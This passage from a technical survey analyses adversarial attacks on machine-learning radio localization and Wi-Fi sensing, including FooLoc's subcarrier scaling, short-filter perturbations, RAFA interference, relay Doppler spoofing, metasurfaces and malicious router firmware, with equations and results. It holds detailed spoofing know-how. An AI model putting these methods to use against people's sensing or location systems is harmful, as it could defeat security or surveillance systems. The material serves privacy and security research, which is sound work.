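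Jiang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on reception in *WiCloak*, a system that hides the location of Wi-Fi devices by multiplying the pilot and the payload on each subcarrier by the same random phase, $e^{j\theta_k}$. It leaves amplitudes unchanged, so no subcarrier loses power. They sent 3,000 altered and 3,000 ordinary packets to a MacBook at each of several distances along a corridor. Reception was similar for both kinds at every distance, falling from above 95% at half a meter to about 80% at 25 m. Results were also similar across the eight combinations of modulation and coding they tried. The argument therefore holds on commercial hardware, at least for phase changes. But these changes would not work against the networks FooLoc attacks, which discard phase. An attacker of a network that reads amplitudes has to move power between subcarriers and accept some loss in reception.

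How much the change degrades the device's own communication depends on how abrupt it is. *IEEE 802.11 CSI randomization to Preserve Location Privacy* (Cominelli, Kosterhon and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to hide a person in a room from a network that reads the CSI of a nearby transmitter. The method amplifies between five and ten randomly placed groups of subcarriers in every symbol of the packet, including the payload. Packets in robust modulations still arrived at an acceptable rate, but at 64-QAM and 256-QAM one receiver could no longer decode the frames correctly. The equation above does not predict this failure, so real transmitters and receivers must depart from it somewhere when the factors change sharply from one subcarrier to the next.

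### A short filter instead of separate factors

Huang and colleagues alter the signal at a later stage. The transmitter starts with one symbol per subcarrier and converts the whole set into a block of time samples with an inverse discrete Fourier transform. It then copies the last $C$ samples of the block to the front as a cyclic prefix, which protects against echoes. Reflected copies of one block arrive late and overlap the next, but if they die out within the prefix, the receiver can discard the prefix and keep a clean block. In that block, the channel multiplies each subcarrier by a single complex number without mixing it with its neighbors, a property called orthogonality.

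The echoes form the channel's impulse response $\bar{h}$, a list of $L$ numbers called taps, one for each sample of delay. At a bandwidth of 20 MHz, each successive tap corresponds to 15 m of extra path.

The device convolves its time signal with a short sequence $\bar{p}$ of $L_p$ taps. In other words, it replaces each sample by a weighted sum of that sample and the $L_p - 1$ samples before it, which amounts to adding echoes of its own. The receiver observes only the combined response $\bar{h} * \bar{p}$. Convolution in time is multiplication in frequency, so the estimate on each subcarrier is

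$$\hat{h}_{n,k} = p_k\, h_{n,k}$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency response of $\bar{p}$, that is, its discrete Fourier transform after padding with zeros. This is FooLoc's equation with $p_k$ in place of $\gamma_k$, except that $p_k$ is complex. The factor is again the same at every receive antenna.

With two taps, $a$ and $b$, and a $K$-point transform, the factor is $p_k = a + b\,e^{-j2\pi k/K}$. If the second tap is a tenth as strong as the first, the size of the factor rises and falls once across the band, between about 0.9 and 1.1. More taps allow faster and more complicated ripples. A single tap multiplies everything by a constant, and Huang and colleagues found that this had no effect on their main system, which discards overall amplitude and phase.

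They hold $\bar{p}$ constant for the whole packet, including the synchronization symbols, pilots and payload, so the data decodes for the reason already given and no part needs special treatment. They also fix the norm of $\bar{p}$ at 1 to keep the transmit power unchanged. The filter still lowers the achievable rate, because it weakens some subcarriers and strengthens others. In their indoor tests at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, an eight-tap filter lowered the rate from 3.27 to about 3 bits per subcarrier. The device can give up some positioning error to gain rate by adding the rate to the objective it maximizes.

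The device could set at most 16 complex taps, compared with the 59,136 complex entries in each outdoor table. Even so, eight taps drawn at random roughly tripled the mean position error.

### The cyclic prefix condition

The device's echoes lengthen the channel's, and the total has to fit within the prefix. Huang and colleagues give the condition

$$L + L_p \leq C + 1$$

If the prefix is 16 samples long and the room's echoes fill six taps, the sequence can have up to 11 taps. This limit is one tap stricter than necessary, because the combined response has $L + L_p - 1$ taps and a 16-sample prefix can handle 17. If the combined response is too long for the prefix, late echoes from one block reach the part of the next block that the receiver keeps, and the subcarriers start to interfere with each other.

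For this reason they criticize earlier schemes that change the frequency symbols directly, including one by Cominelli and colleagues and *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020), which rotates the phase of each subcarrier to hide a device's hardware fingerprint. Arbitrary factors on $K$ subcarriers correspond to a sequence with up to $K$ taps, much longer than any prefix. They argue that such a change is likely to destroy orthogonality and damage the link. FooLoc also multiplies frequency symbols directly, so the objection would apply to it.

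The factors that FooLoc uses look especially bad by this test. For example, the smooth ripple $\gamma_k = 1 + 0.1\cos(2\pi k/K)$ produces, in the time domain, the original signal plus one echo a sample late and another a sample early. The transform represents the early echo as one that is $K-1$ samples late, so the sequence has length $K$. The same happens with any real-valued factors that aren't all equal.

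The criticism holds only if the device applies the long sequence after adding the prefix. A device that multiplies its symbols by $\gamma_k$, then transforms them and then copies the last $C$ samples to the front has only sent different symbols. The physical channel still has the same $L$ taps, so the prefix has nothing extra to absorb. Li and Mitra (2025) make this point in *Delay-Angle Information Spoofing for Channel State Information-Free Location-Privacy Enhancement* about their own per-subcarrier scheme, which leaves the physical channel unchanged and therefore does not need a longer prefix. WiCloak is a harder test because its phases are independent from one subcarrier to the next, which corresponds to a sequence as long as the whole block. Jiang and colleagues apply these phases before the transform, and their packets arrived about as often as ordinary ones.

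The short filter still has two advantages. A device can apply it to a finished signal, without access to the stage where the symbols are separate. Also, some receivers reduce noise by averaging their estimates over neighboring subcarriers, which is safe only if the channel changes slowly across the band. A short filter meets that condition, but independent factors could violate it and leave the receiver with a poor estimate. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* also warns that careless randomization can degrade or break the link.

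### The parallel with recoloring an image

Huang and colleagues compare their attack to the functional attacks that Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced for images in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. An ordinary additive attack changes each of $n$ pixels by its own amount, whereas a functional attack applies one function to them all:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \rightarrow (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

The radio attack resembles a change to a picture that turns every red pixel light red. One short sequence alters the entire table, and the attacker can't adjust entries one by one.

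The parallel with functional attacks is otherwise loose. A functional attack must change equal values in the same way wherever they are in the image, whereas the device scales all entries on a subcarrier by the same factor, whatever their values. If antenna 2 in the example had measured 0.8 on subcarrier 3, the device would have scaled that value by 0.90 but antenna 1's 0.8 on subcarrier 2 by 0.95. The two kinds of change coincide when $f(x) = cx$, which darkens or lightens a whole image. In radio this is the single-tap case, which Huang and colleagues' main system ignores. Laidlaw and Feizi choose uniform changes because people notice them less, which permits larger ones, while a device with one antenna has no alternative.

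In their experiments, recoloring alone cut the accuracy of a standard image classifier, trained on small photographs in ten classes, to 3.0%. Restricting an attacker to one shared function can therefore leave a network very fragile.

### Devices with more than one antenna

The repetitive property depends on the device having a single transmit antenna. With two, the device can multiply each antenna's signal by a different factor, so every receive antenna measures a different mixture. Suppose the channels from the device's two antennas to receive antenna 1 are 1.0 and 0.2, and those to receive antenna 2 are 0.6 and 0.8. Sending from the first antenna alone gives readings of 1.0 and 0.6. Factors of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.92 and 0.62, so the ratio between the receive antennas falls from 1.67 to 1.48, a change no single-antenna device could make. A device with at least as many antennas as the receiver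 could in principle set every entry of the table if it knew all the channels and none duplicated another.

Knowing the channels is the hard part, and recent work on location privacy tries to avoid needing that knowledge. Li and Mitra have the device add a constant shift to the delay and departure angle of every path, which requires no channel knowledge, but their target is a receiver that computes position from geometry rather than with a trained network. *From Pilot to Precoding Design* (2026) studies devices that can adjust only how they combine their antennas, and uses that adjustment to falsify the angles a base station estimates. Other schemes switch between transmit antennas on a secret schedule, according to *Privacy-Preserving Localization via Transmit Antenna Selection and Permutation* (2026). FooLoc's model excludes all of these methods because Xiao and colleagues assume clients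 with one antenna, such as smartphones and vacuum robots.

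## Third view: interference from another transmitter or a reflecting surface

Some systems locate people who carry no device. A person in a room reflects and blocks radio waves, so a network can learn to locate the person from the CSI between two fixed Wi-Fi units. An attacker usually controls neither unit, but a neighbor can still send a radio signal into the room. On the third view, an adversarial example is the CSI table that the receiver measures while someone else's signal is present. A bystander could interfere in the same way with a system that locates phones.

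### A second signal in the channel estimate

Suppose the legitimate transmitter sends the pilot $s_k$ on subcarrier $k$ while the attacker sends $a_k$. The attacker's signal reaches antenna $n$ through its own channel, $g_{n,k}$. The receiver picks up the sum of the two signals and some noise $w_{n,k}$:

$$y_{n,k} = h_{n,k}s_k + g_{n,k}a_k + w_{n,k}$$

It then divides by the pilot it expects:

$$\hat{h}_{n,k} = h_{n,k} + \frac{g_{n,k}a_k}{s_k} + \frac{w_{n,k}}{s_k}$$

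The receiver gets one number per antenna and subcarrier and can't separate the true channel from the attacker's contribution. Ordinary interference enters the measurement in the same way. *IS WARS*, an attack on activity recognition, starts from the fact that ZigBee, Bluetooth and cellular signals already disturb Wi-Fi sensing at 2.4 GHz.

The perturbation is additive again, as in a digital attack, but an attacker with one antenna chooses only one number per subcarrier, $a_k$, however many antennas the receiver has. Suppose two receiver antennas have true channels of 1.0 and 0.6 and attacker channels of 0.2 and 0.8. If the attacker sends the pilot scaled by 0.1, the receiver measures 1.02 and 0.68. The ratio between the antennas falls from 1.67 to 1.5, a change that a single-antenna device scaling its own pilots could not make. But the attacker can't raise the first antenna's value by 0.08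 and the second's by 0.02, because its channels fix the ratio between the two changes.

That example assumes the attacker's wave arrives in step with the pilot. An independent transmitter has its own clock and oscillator, so the two waves meet with an unpredictable phase difference. If the attacker's wave arrives half a cycle late, the same transmission gives amplitudes of 0.98 and 0.52. If it arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the amplitudes are 1.00 and 0.605, almost the same as without the attack.

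A delay $\Delta t$ also rotates each subcarrier by a different angle. With a random phase $\phi$, and leaving out the noise, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{h}_{n,k} = h_{n,k} + g_{n,k}\frac{a_k}{s_k}\,e^{j(\phi - 2\pi f_k \Delta t)}$$

A delay of 50 nanoseconds adds one full turn of phase across a 20 MHz band, as it does for a late reflection. A pattern the attacker designed to raise every amplitude would then raise amplitudes in one part of the band and lower them in another.

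An independent transmitter also cannot protect the payload as FooLoc does, by scaling the data along with the pilots. If it interferes only with the pilots, the receiver divides a correct payload by a false channel estimate. Continuing to transmit during the payload adds interference there as well.

### Transmitters that act independently

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, built an attack called RAFA around these difficulties. Their attacker has one antenna, low power and no coordination with either end of the link. It also doesn't know the true channel $h$. They therefore look for one perturbation $v$, with $v_k = a_k/s_k$, that works on average over many channels and many random timings:

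$$\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{H,\phi,\Delta t}\ L\big(f(P(H + T_{\phi,\Delta t}(v))),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is a channel table from the training data, $T$ applies the attacker's channel and the random phase, delay and noise, $P$ is the receiver's processing, $f$ is the network and $y$ is the correct answer. Maximizing the loss makes the attack untargeted. Some steps in $P$ have no usable gradient, so Liu and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations.

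The attacker still needs $g$, which only the receiver could measure directly. RAFA relies on reciprocity, the principle that a radio channel is the same in both directions apart from hardware effects. The attacker listens to the base station's regular broadcasts, estimates the channel from the base station to itself, and uses that estimate for the channel in the other direction. The base station transmits with more power, and the attacker corrects for the difference with figures from public regulatory filings. Computing one perturbation took 13 seconds on average on a low-end graphics card, so the perturbation is out of date if the attacker's channel changes in that time.

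Liu and colleagues attacked two networks. One of them, FIRE, does not estimate location. It predicts the channel from a base station to a phone, given the channel in the other direction. They attacked it with real radios in a 10 by 7 m laboratory, placing a device that stood in for the phone at 16 positions. The signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predictions fell by about 4.1 dB from 17.8 dB, roughly twice as much as it fell under random noise of the same budget.

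The second network, DLoc, does locate devices. It takes CSI from four access points with four antennas each and outputs coordinates. Liu and colleagues did not have the robot needed to record true positions for training it afresh, so they simulated the attack on the DLoc team's recorded data, drawing the attacker's channels at random from the same recordings. RAFA raised the median error of 1.04 m by 0.71 m, and in 30% of cases it raised the error by more than 1 m. Random noise and a universal perturbation computed without modeling the channel or timing each added less than 0.1 m.

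That result required strong interference. The budget allowed each entry of $v$ to reach 50% of the average channel amplitude, and the interference carried 51.8% as much power as the user's signal, a ratio of about −3 dB. Against FIRE at a 20% budget, it carried 4.7% as much. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to one antenna having to influence sixteen spread out in space. Timing also mattered more for DLoc. When they left random timing out of the design, the effect on DLoc's median error shrank by 73.4%, compared with a 7.5% loss of effect on FIRE. Each of DLoc's four access points receives the perturbation with its own misalignment.

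Later papers do not clearly distinguish the two tests. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, say that RAFA was demonstrated only on a localization system. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, call it a physical attack on such a system. RAFA's radio experiments were all on FIRE.

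Cao and colleagues did transmit against a localization network. Their attack, WiIntruder, uses the same equation, with one antenna and an unsynchronized transmitter, and it too is untargeted. RAFA had already worked against FIRE in simulation without access to FIRE's structure or parameters, through a substitute network trained for the same task. WiIntruder is meant to use a single perturbation that works across different networks and sensing tasks. To find it, Cao and colleagues used three public models, for gestures, breathing and user authentication. They weighted the optimization towards features that depend on what the person is doing, which different models should share, and away from features specific to one model. They searched with a particle swarm, which moves many candidate solutions around and needs no gradients. They then trained a generator to produce variants of the best perturbation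 and switched between variants every 0.2 seconds, so that the signal would not have one fixed pattern.

Cao and colleagues optimized the perturbation without using the localization network, DAFI, which assigns a person to one of eight positions. The attack lowered DAFI's accuracy by 78.4%, apparently in percentage points, which leaves at most 21.6%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Among the attacks in this group, this is the most direct evidence that a stranger's transmission can defeat a localization network over the air. However, because the network picks from eight labels, the result does not show how many meters the estimated position moved. The perturbation is also not clearly small, because its bound is the largest change in signal energy while the person was moving. The attacker can therefore alter the channel about as much as a moving person does.

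### Relays and reflecting surfaces

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by sending the transmitter's own signal back into the room. Suppose a relay receives the pilot through a channel $q_k$, multiplies it by $Ae^{j\theta}$ and forwards it. The attacker's signal is then $a_k = Ae^{j\theta}q_k s_k$, and the pilot cancels when the receiver divides by it:

$$\hat{h}_{n,k} = h_{n,k} + Ae^{j\theta}\,g_{n,k}\,q_k$$

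The relay appears to the receiver as one more reflected path, and any delay in the relay makes that path look longer. The payload takes the same extra path as the pilots, so the receiver can in principle still decode it if the delay stays within the cyclic prefix and $\theta$ changes little during a packet.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WiAdv*, used a full-duplex radio, which can transmit and receive at the same time, to attack Widar3.0, a system that recognizes six hand gestures. Gestures show up in CSI as Doppler shifts, because a moving hand keeps changing the length of a reflected path. WiAdv fakes a shift of $f_D$ by turning the relay's phase steadily:

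$$\theta(t) = 2\pi f_D t$$

At 5 GHz, a 30 Hz shift corresponds to a path that lengthens or shortens by 1.8 m per second. The attacker raises the relay's power until the false movement masks the real one.

The attack is targeted and black-box. For each of the 30 pairs of a real gesture and a different target gesture, the attacker tries sequences of Doppler shifts offline and observes the system's label and confidence. A constant shift worked for 63.3% of pairs, and shifts that change during the gesture worked for 93.3%. In physical tests of the strategies found, success averaged 73.64% for constant shifts and 70.35% for changing shifts. If pairs without a strategy count as failures and the tests were spread evenly over the rest, those rates become about 47% and 66%.

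Zhou and colleagues explain that they could not simply replay a recorded gesture because Widar3.0 uses six receivers. A real hand produces a different Doppler shift at each receiver, while a relay with an ordinary antenna produces nearly the same shift at all six. They also found little use in faking several shifts at once, since many systems keep only the strongest. A relay has even fewer ways to attack a fingerprinting network that takes a single CSI table as input, because the attacker can't use changes over time. WiAdv's success rates are therefore a poor guide to how far a relay could move a position estimate.

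A reconfigurable reflecting surface, also called a metasurface, does the relay's job without a transmitter. It is a panel of many small elements, each of which reflects radio waves with an adjustable phase. If element $m$ reflects with coefficient $r_m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{h}_{n,k} = h_{n,k} + \sum_m r_m\, g_{n,m,k}\, q_{m,k}$$

A passive element can't amplify, so $|r_m| \leq 1$. Many elements, each with its own channels, give the attacker more control over the differences between receive antennas than one relay antenna would. But the signal weakens on the way to the panel and again on the way to the receiver, so in open space its amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the two distances. For a transmitter and receiver 10 m apart, a panel half a meter from the transmitter therefore returns a signal with about five times the amplitude it would have if the panel were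 halfway between them.

In *RISiren* (2024), Jiang, Yang and colleagues used a reflecting surface to attack wireless sensing, including through walls. According to *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025), which repeats the attack, the surface switches between two states with timing that imitates the Doppler signature of a human activity that is not taking place. In the repeat experiment, the attacker put the surface next to the transmitter, and the receiver tried to infer activities from CSI over time. The attack is targeted in the sense that the attacker chooses which activity to fake, but the receiver's output is an activity, not a location.

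*RIStealth* (2023) uses a reflecting surface to attack Wi-Fi intrusion detection. An intrusion detector has only two possible answers, so only one of them can be wrong, and targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues argue that interference from a surface resembles natural reflections and is harder to detect than an active radio. They also criticize most earlier surface attacks for assuming that the surface completely covers the object it is meant to disguise, which limits their use in real rooms.

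The newest work of this kind, *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026), again uses a surface to falsify what a sensing system detects. It cites studies on sensing breathing and movement from beamforming feedback, a compressed description of the channel that Wi-Fi devices send without encryption. A receiver computes that feedback from its channel estimate, so a false path in the estimate would carry over into the feedback.

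### Two attacks on the border with the second view

When a system senses a person, an attacker who takes over its transmitter is again a third party, but the mathematics is the same as when a device alters its own pilots. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who installs malicious firmware on a Wi-Fi router to scale its pilots. They confirmed the effect on the channel estimate with two software-defined radios, whose signals a computer controls directly. Tripling one pilot raised the measured amplitude from 1.19 to 3.59. The perturbation needs no synchronization because it is part of the packet.

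Li and colleagues tested the attack on activity recognition and user authentication, not localization, with 35 volunteers in three rooms. One perturbation had to work whatever the person was doing. Over the air, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer 90.47% of the time for activities and 83.83% for identities. The paper also reports success rates of 89.83% and 86.33% for untargeted attacks, but these come from stored data. They define untargeted success as the fall in accuracy, so it can't exceed the clean accuracy, which was 96.57% for activities.

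Unlike FooLoc, this attack leaves the payload unscaled. Its factors can range from 0.5 to 3, while FooLoc's vary by at most 15% either way. The receiver should therefore misjudge the strength of the data symbols, yet average packet loss rose only from 14.24% to 16.23%, possibly because the simplest Wi-Fi modulations carry their bits in the signs of the symbols, which positive factors do not change. A modulation that uses many amplitude levels would probably lose more packets.

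Li and colleagues argue that attacks using a separate signal, including RAFA and WiAdv, corrupt the payload and can be detected from the lost packets. The equations support this for RAFA. The argument applies less clearly to WiAdv, because its relay forwards the payload along with the pilots.

Their attack also transferred poorly between networks. A perturbation computed on one convolutional network succeeded only 49.05% of the time on another with fewer layers. Against a transformer, a different kind of network, success was 20.01%, little better than the one-in-six rate of guessing among six activities. WiIntruder, in contrast, seriously degraded models and tasks it was not optimized on. Its feature weighting may explain part of the difference, since accuracy fell further with the weighting than without it. But WiIntruder only has to cause a wrong answer, and it sets its perturbation budget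 by the size of a person's movements.

The attacker in Ezemaduka and Abouzeid, in *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization* (2025), is the located device itself: someone who transmits on a frequency without permission. Sensors spread over the area report RSS, and a convolutional network turns their readings into a position. The violator has an array of antennas and can send more power in some directions than others. With $K$ violators, sensor $i$ reads

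$$r_i = \sum_{v=1}^{K} |\mathbf{w}_v^H \mathbf{h}_{v,i}|^2\, d_{v,i}^{-\alpha} + n_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_v$ holds the weights that violator $v$ applies to its antennas, $\mathbf{h}_{v,i}$ describes the direction to the sensor, $d_{v,i}$ is the distance and $\alpha$ sets how fast power falls with distance. At the sensors, each violator's signal interferes with the measurement of the others, as in the third view. The experiments cover only $K = 1$, where the attack changes the device's own transmission.

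With $\alpha = 2$, a sensor 20 m from the violator normally measures a quarter of the power measured by one 10 m away. If the violator sends four times as much power towards the farther sensor, both accurately measure the same power, and the network may place the transmitter midway between them. The attack is untargeted because the violator maximizes the squared position error, subject to keeping the link to its own receiver above a set quality.

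Ezemaduka and Abouzeid simulated a 100 by 100 m area. With 16 antenna elements and a required signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB at the violator's receiver, the localization error grew up to fivefold, and with 128 elements it grew more than tenfold. More sensors helped the defender, but even with one in every square meter, an eight-element array still raised the error up to threefold. A stricter signal-to-noise requirement left less power for deception. In some of those runs, the false position lay in the direction of the violator's receiver, which could reveal the receiver.

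These simulations assume that the violator knows the network and every sensor's position, and that power falls smoothly with distance, with no walls or reflections. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid also report only the runs in which the optimization converged, so the multiples describe attacks that found a workable beam, not the average over all attempts.

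## Targeted and untargeted success when the answer is a place

However the false channel estimate arises, the network turns it into a position, and researchers must then decide whether the attack succeeded. This is easier with a classifier. In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues attack networks that classify gestures made near a Wi-Fi link, so they can use the definitions of success from image classification unchanged. Their best success rates were 97% for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones.

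Estimated coordinates are almost never exactly right, so they meet the untargeted condition even without an attack. They also almost never fall exactly on a chosen point, so an attack that brought the estimate to within a millimeter of its target would still fail the targeted condition. Both conditions therefore need a tolerance in meters, and the success rate depends on the size of that tolerance.

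Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Learning-based Localization*, use almost no tolerance. Their network locates a radio transmitter from the signal strengths that sensors report across 4 km² of a university campus. In their simplest attack, someone submits one fake report with a random location and a random but plausible strength, and any increase in the location error counts as success. The attack succeeded in about 10% of 3,000 tests. The rate is probably low partly because the network produces a map and takes its brightest pixel as the position, so many fake reports may leave the answer unchanged. If the network output coordinates directly, almost every fake report would shift the estimate a little, and these random shifts would raise the error at least half the time. An extra centimeter of error would also count as much as an extra kilometer.

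### Two distances in place of one label

Xiao and colleagues define success for FooLoc with two separate tolerances. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the attacker's true spot, $\mathbf{q}$ the spot where the attacker wants to appear, $f(\hat{x})$ the network's estimate from the altered CSI, and $D$ the straight-line distance. The conditions are

$$\text{targeted:} \quad D(f(\hat{x}), \mathbf{q}) \leq d_{max}$$
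$$\text{untargeted:} \quad D(f(\hat{x}), \mathbf{p}) \geq d_{min}$$

On a floor plan, a targeted attack succeeds if the estimate falls inside a small disc of radius $d_{max}$ around $\mathbf{q}$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the estimate is at least $d_{min}$ from $\mathbf{p}$ in any direction. The attack success rate is the share of altered measurements that meet the relevant condition.

With labels, every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but with places this is guaranteed only if the target $\mathbf{q}$ is at least $d_{min} + d_{max}$ from the true position $\mathbf{p}$. Suppose $d_{min}$ is 2.6 m, $d_{max}$ is 0.75 m and the target is 2.7 m from the true position. An estimate 0.7 m short of the target is a targeted success, but it is an untargeted failure because it is only 2 m from the true position.

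### The objective, term by term

FooLoc searches for its scaling factors by minimizing a single expression that covers both kinds of attack:

$$\mathcal{J} = (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(f(\hat{x}), \mathbf{q}) - d_{max}\big]^+ + \omega\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{min} - D(f(\hat{x}), \mathbf{p})\big]^+$$

- $\omega$ is a switch. It is 0 for a targeted attack, which leaves only the left-hand term, and 1 for an untargeted attack, which leaves only the right-hand one.
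- $[a]^+$ means the larger of $a$ and 0. Functions of this shape are called hinges, because they are flat up to a point and then rise in a straight line.
- $D(f(\hat{x}), \mathbf{q}) - d_{max}$ is how far the estimate still has to travel to enter the target disc.
- $d_{min} - D(f(\hat{x}), \mathbf{p})$ is how far it still has to travel to leave the disc around the true spot.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many measurements from the same spot, since one set of factors has to work on all of them. The hinge applies to each measurement before the averaging.

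If the estimates for four measurements lie 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0 m from the target and $d_{max} = 0.75$ m, the penalties are 0, 0, 0.25 and 1.25, so the average is 0.375 and the success rate is 50%. The two estimates inside the disc have no further influence on the factors. Xiao and colleagues say they chose this design for speed, because the search can skip measurements that already succeed. The design also keeps the search's objective close to the success rate. A search that minimized the average distance could lower its objective by moving the 0.7 m estimate to 0.4 m while the other two stayed outside the disc, which would leave the success rate at 50%.

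The hinge term gives the attacker no reason to hit the center of the disc. The full optimization problem also penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring factors and limits their size to make the attack hard to notice.

### Choosing the tolerances

In the main experiment, the surveyed spots were 1.5 m apart, and Xiao and colleagues set $d_{max}$ to half that, 0.75 m. Discs of this radius around adjacent spots touch but do not overlap, so an estimate cannot count as a hit on both.

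They set $d_{min}$ at each spot to the 90th-percentile error, the distance that 90% of the unattacked estimates stay within, plus half the spacing. At most a tenth of the unattacked estimates can then count as successful attacks, and in practice 0.1% or fewer did. They chose the targets by the same rule, taking the nearest test spots outside a circle around each true spot with a radius of the 90th-percentile error plus 0.75 m. Only the worst tenth of unattacked estimates could land in a target disc, and again only about 0.1% did.

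This method makes the numbers meaningful for one network but harder to compare between two. If one network has a 90th-percentile error of 1 m and another 4 m, the attacker has to move the estimate 1.75 m for the first and 4.75 m for the second before an untargeted attack counts as a success. The less accurate network also gets more distant targets.

### What FooLoc achieved

The offline experiment took place in the 12 by 18 m meeting room. A router with two antennas acted as the access point and a router with one antenna as the attacker's device, both at 2.4 GHz. Xiao and colleagues trained the networks on measurements from the 40 surveyed spots, then moved the device to 40 other spots nearby and recorded the channel in both directions. They computed the factors from the access point's transmissions to the device, which a real attacker could record. They then multiplied these factors into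 the stored measurements of the device's transmissions to the access point, without transmitting the altered signal.

One network had six fully connected layers, and the other had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The rule for choosing targets gave 119 pairs of true and target spots for the fully connected network and 116 for the convolutional one, about three targets per spot.

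| Offline result | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: median distance from true spot | 0.60 m | 0.54 m |
| No attack: median distance from target | 1.59 m | 1.56 m |
| Targeted attack: median distance from target | 0.53 m | 0.55 m |
| Targeted attack: median distance from true spot | 1.48 m | 1.28 m |
| Targeted success rate | 74.1% | 71.8% |
| Untargeted attack: median distance from true spot | 3.30 m | 3.45 m |
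| Untargeted success rate | 94.4% | 92.4% |

The average success rates are 73.0% for targeted attacks and 93.4% for untargeted ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to untargeted attacks being able to push the estimate in any direction, while targeted attacks have fewer directions available and must meet a stricter distance requirement.

The targets were close to the true spots, and many were closer than the overall figures suggest. The fully connected network's 90th-percentile error over the whole room was 1.85 m. If that number had set the size of every circle, each target would have been more than 2.6 m from the true spot, and the 74% of estimates that landed within 0.75 m of a target would all have been at least 1.85 m from the true spot. But the estimates' median distance from the true spot was 1.48 m, so many targets must have been nearer. This would happen if each spot had its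 own error and its own circle. A typical targeted attack in this room moved the estimate by one or two grid spacings.

The online experiment sent the altered signals through the air. Two WARP boards, programmable radios for research, acted as access point and device at 5 GHz in a corridor with busy stairs at one end. Xiao and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 measurements at each of ten spots 0.6 m apart and attacked from ten other spots. They again set $d_{max}$ to half the spacing, now 0.3 m, and chose targets 1.8 m from the true spot. Targeted attacks succeeded 65.7% of the time on the fully connected network and 77.5% on the convolutional one, averaging 71.6%. Untargeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on both, averaging 99.5%.

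Success rates vary widely between the pairs of spots in these averages. For one pair in the corridor, every estimate from the fully connected network landed in the target disc, although the network's average was 65.7%. Reporting results for the easiest, a random and the hardest target, as Carlini and Wagner do, would show this spread. FooLoc's targets all lie at a similar, short distance, so the results do not show how the success rate falls as the target moves farther away.

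### What a random estimate would score

To see what the two rates mean, imagine a network that ignores its input and returns a uniformly random point in the 12 by 18 m room. The room has an area of 216 m². A disc of radius 0.75 m around a target away from the walls covers 1.77 m², so the random estimate hits it

$$\frac{\pi \times 0.75^2}{216} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the time. A disc of radius 2.6 m around the true spot covers 21.2 m², so the random estimate lies outside it

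$$1 - \frac{\pi \times 2.6^2}{216} \approx 90\%$$

of the time. Near a wall part of the disc falls outside the room, and the second figure rises further, to about 95% for a spot right against the wall.

FooLoc's targeted success rate of 73% is roughly ninety times what random answers would get, while its untargeted rate of 93% is about what random answers would get. The untargeted attack still had an effect, since unattacked estimates passed the same test at most 0.1% of the time. But a rate near 93% shows only that the network no longer places the device at the right spot, not how well the attacker controls the estimate.

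The 2.6 m figure is illustrative. It combines the fully connected network's overall 90th-percentile error with half the spacing, whereas the experiment used a separate $d_{min}$ for each spot. Where the network is accurate, $d_{min}$ might be 1.5 m, and a random estimate would then succeed 97% of the time. The random rates also assume that the estimate could fall anywhere in the room, but a network trained only on the 40 surveyed spots may produce estimates only near them. If each spot stands for a square of 1.5 by 1.5 m, the squares cover 90 m², and the random rates become about 2% for a target and 76% for a displacement of at least 2.6 m.

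The median errors are harder to explain by chance, and they show that the untargeted attack left a good deal of information about the user's location in the estimate. Random estimates would have a median error of at least 5.9 m across the 216 m² room, or at least 3.8 m within the surveyed 90 m². FooLoc's untargeted medians were 3.30 m and 3.45 m. For a user who wants privacy, an estimate that is wrong by 3.3 m may still reveal which end of the room they are in.

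A uniformly random estimate is too weak a baseline for the targeted rate, because the targets were close by. A stronger baseline is an attack that moves the estimate exactly the right distance but in a random direction. With a target 2 m away and a tolerance of 0.75 m, that attack would succeed 12% of the time. FooLoc's 73% is six times that, so it steered the estimate.

If the corridor's ten spots formed a single line, that line was 5.4 m long, and a random point on it would fall within 0.3 m of most targets 11% of the time. An untargeted attack is less likely to succeed by chance there than in the meeting room. With a $d_{min}$ of 1 m, a random point would be far enough from a spot in the middle of the line only 63% of the time. The corridor's rate of over 99% may therefore be stronger evidence than the meeting room's 93%, though Xiao and colleagues do not report the $d_{min}$ they used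 in the corridor. Randomly altering the signal is a better control than choosing a random position, and they include this control in their test of an attacker who does not know the network.

### Distance from the truth or from the estimate

FooLoc's untargeted condition requires the attacker to know their own position, which Xiao and colleagues assume. Huang and colleagues avoid this. Let $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the network's estimate without the attack and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{adv}$ its estimate with the filter $\bar{p}$ applied. Their strongest attacker looks for

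$$\max_{\bar{p}}\ \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{adv}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar{p}\| = 1$$

The attacker needs the network and the measured CSI, but not the true position. The attack also has no threshold, so it has no success rate. The attacker only tries to make a distance as large as possible.

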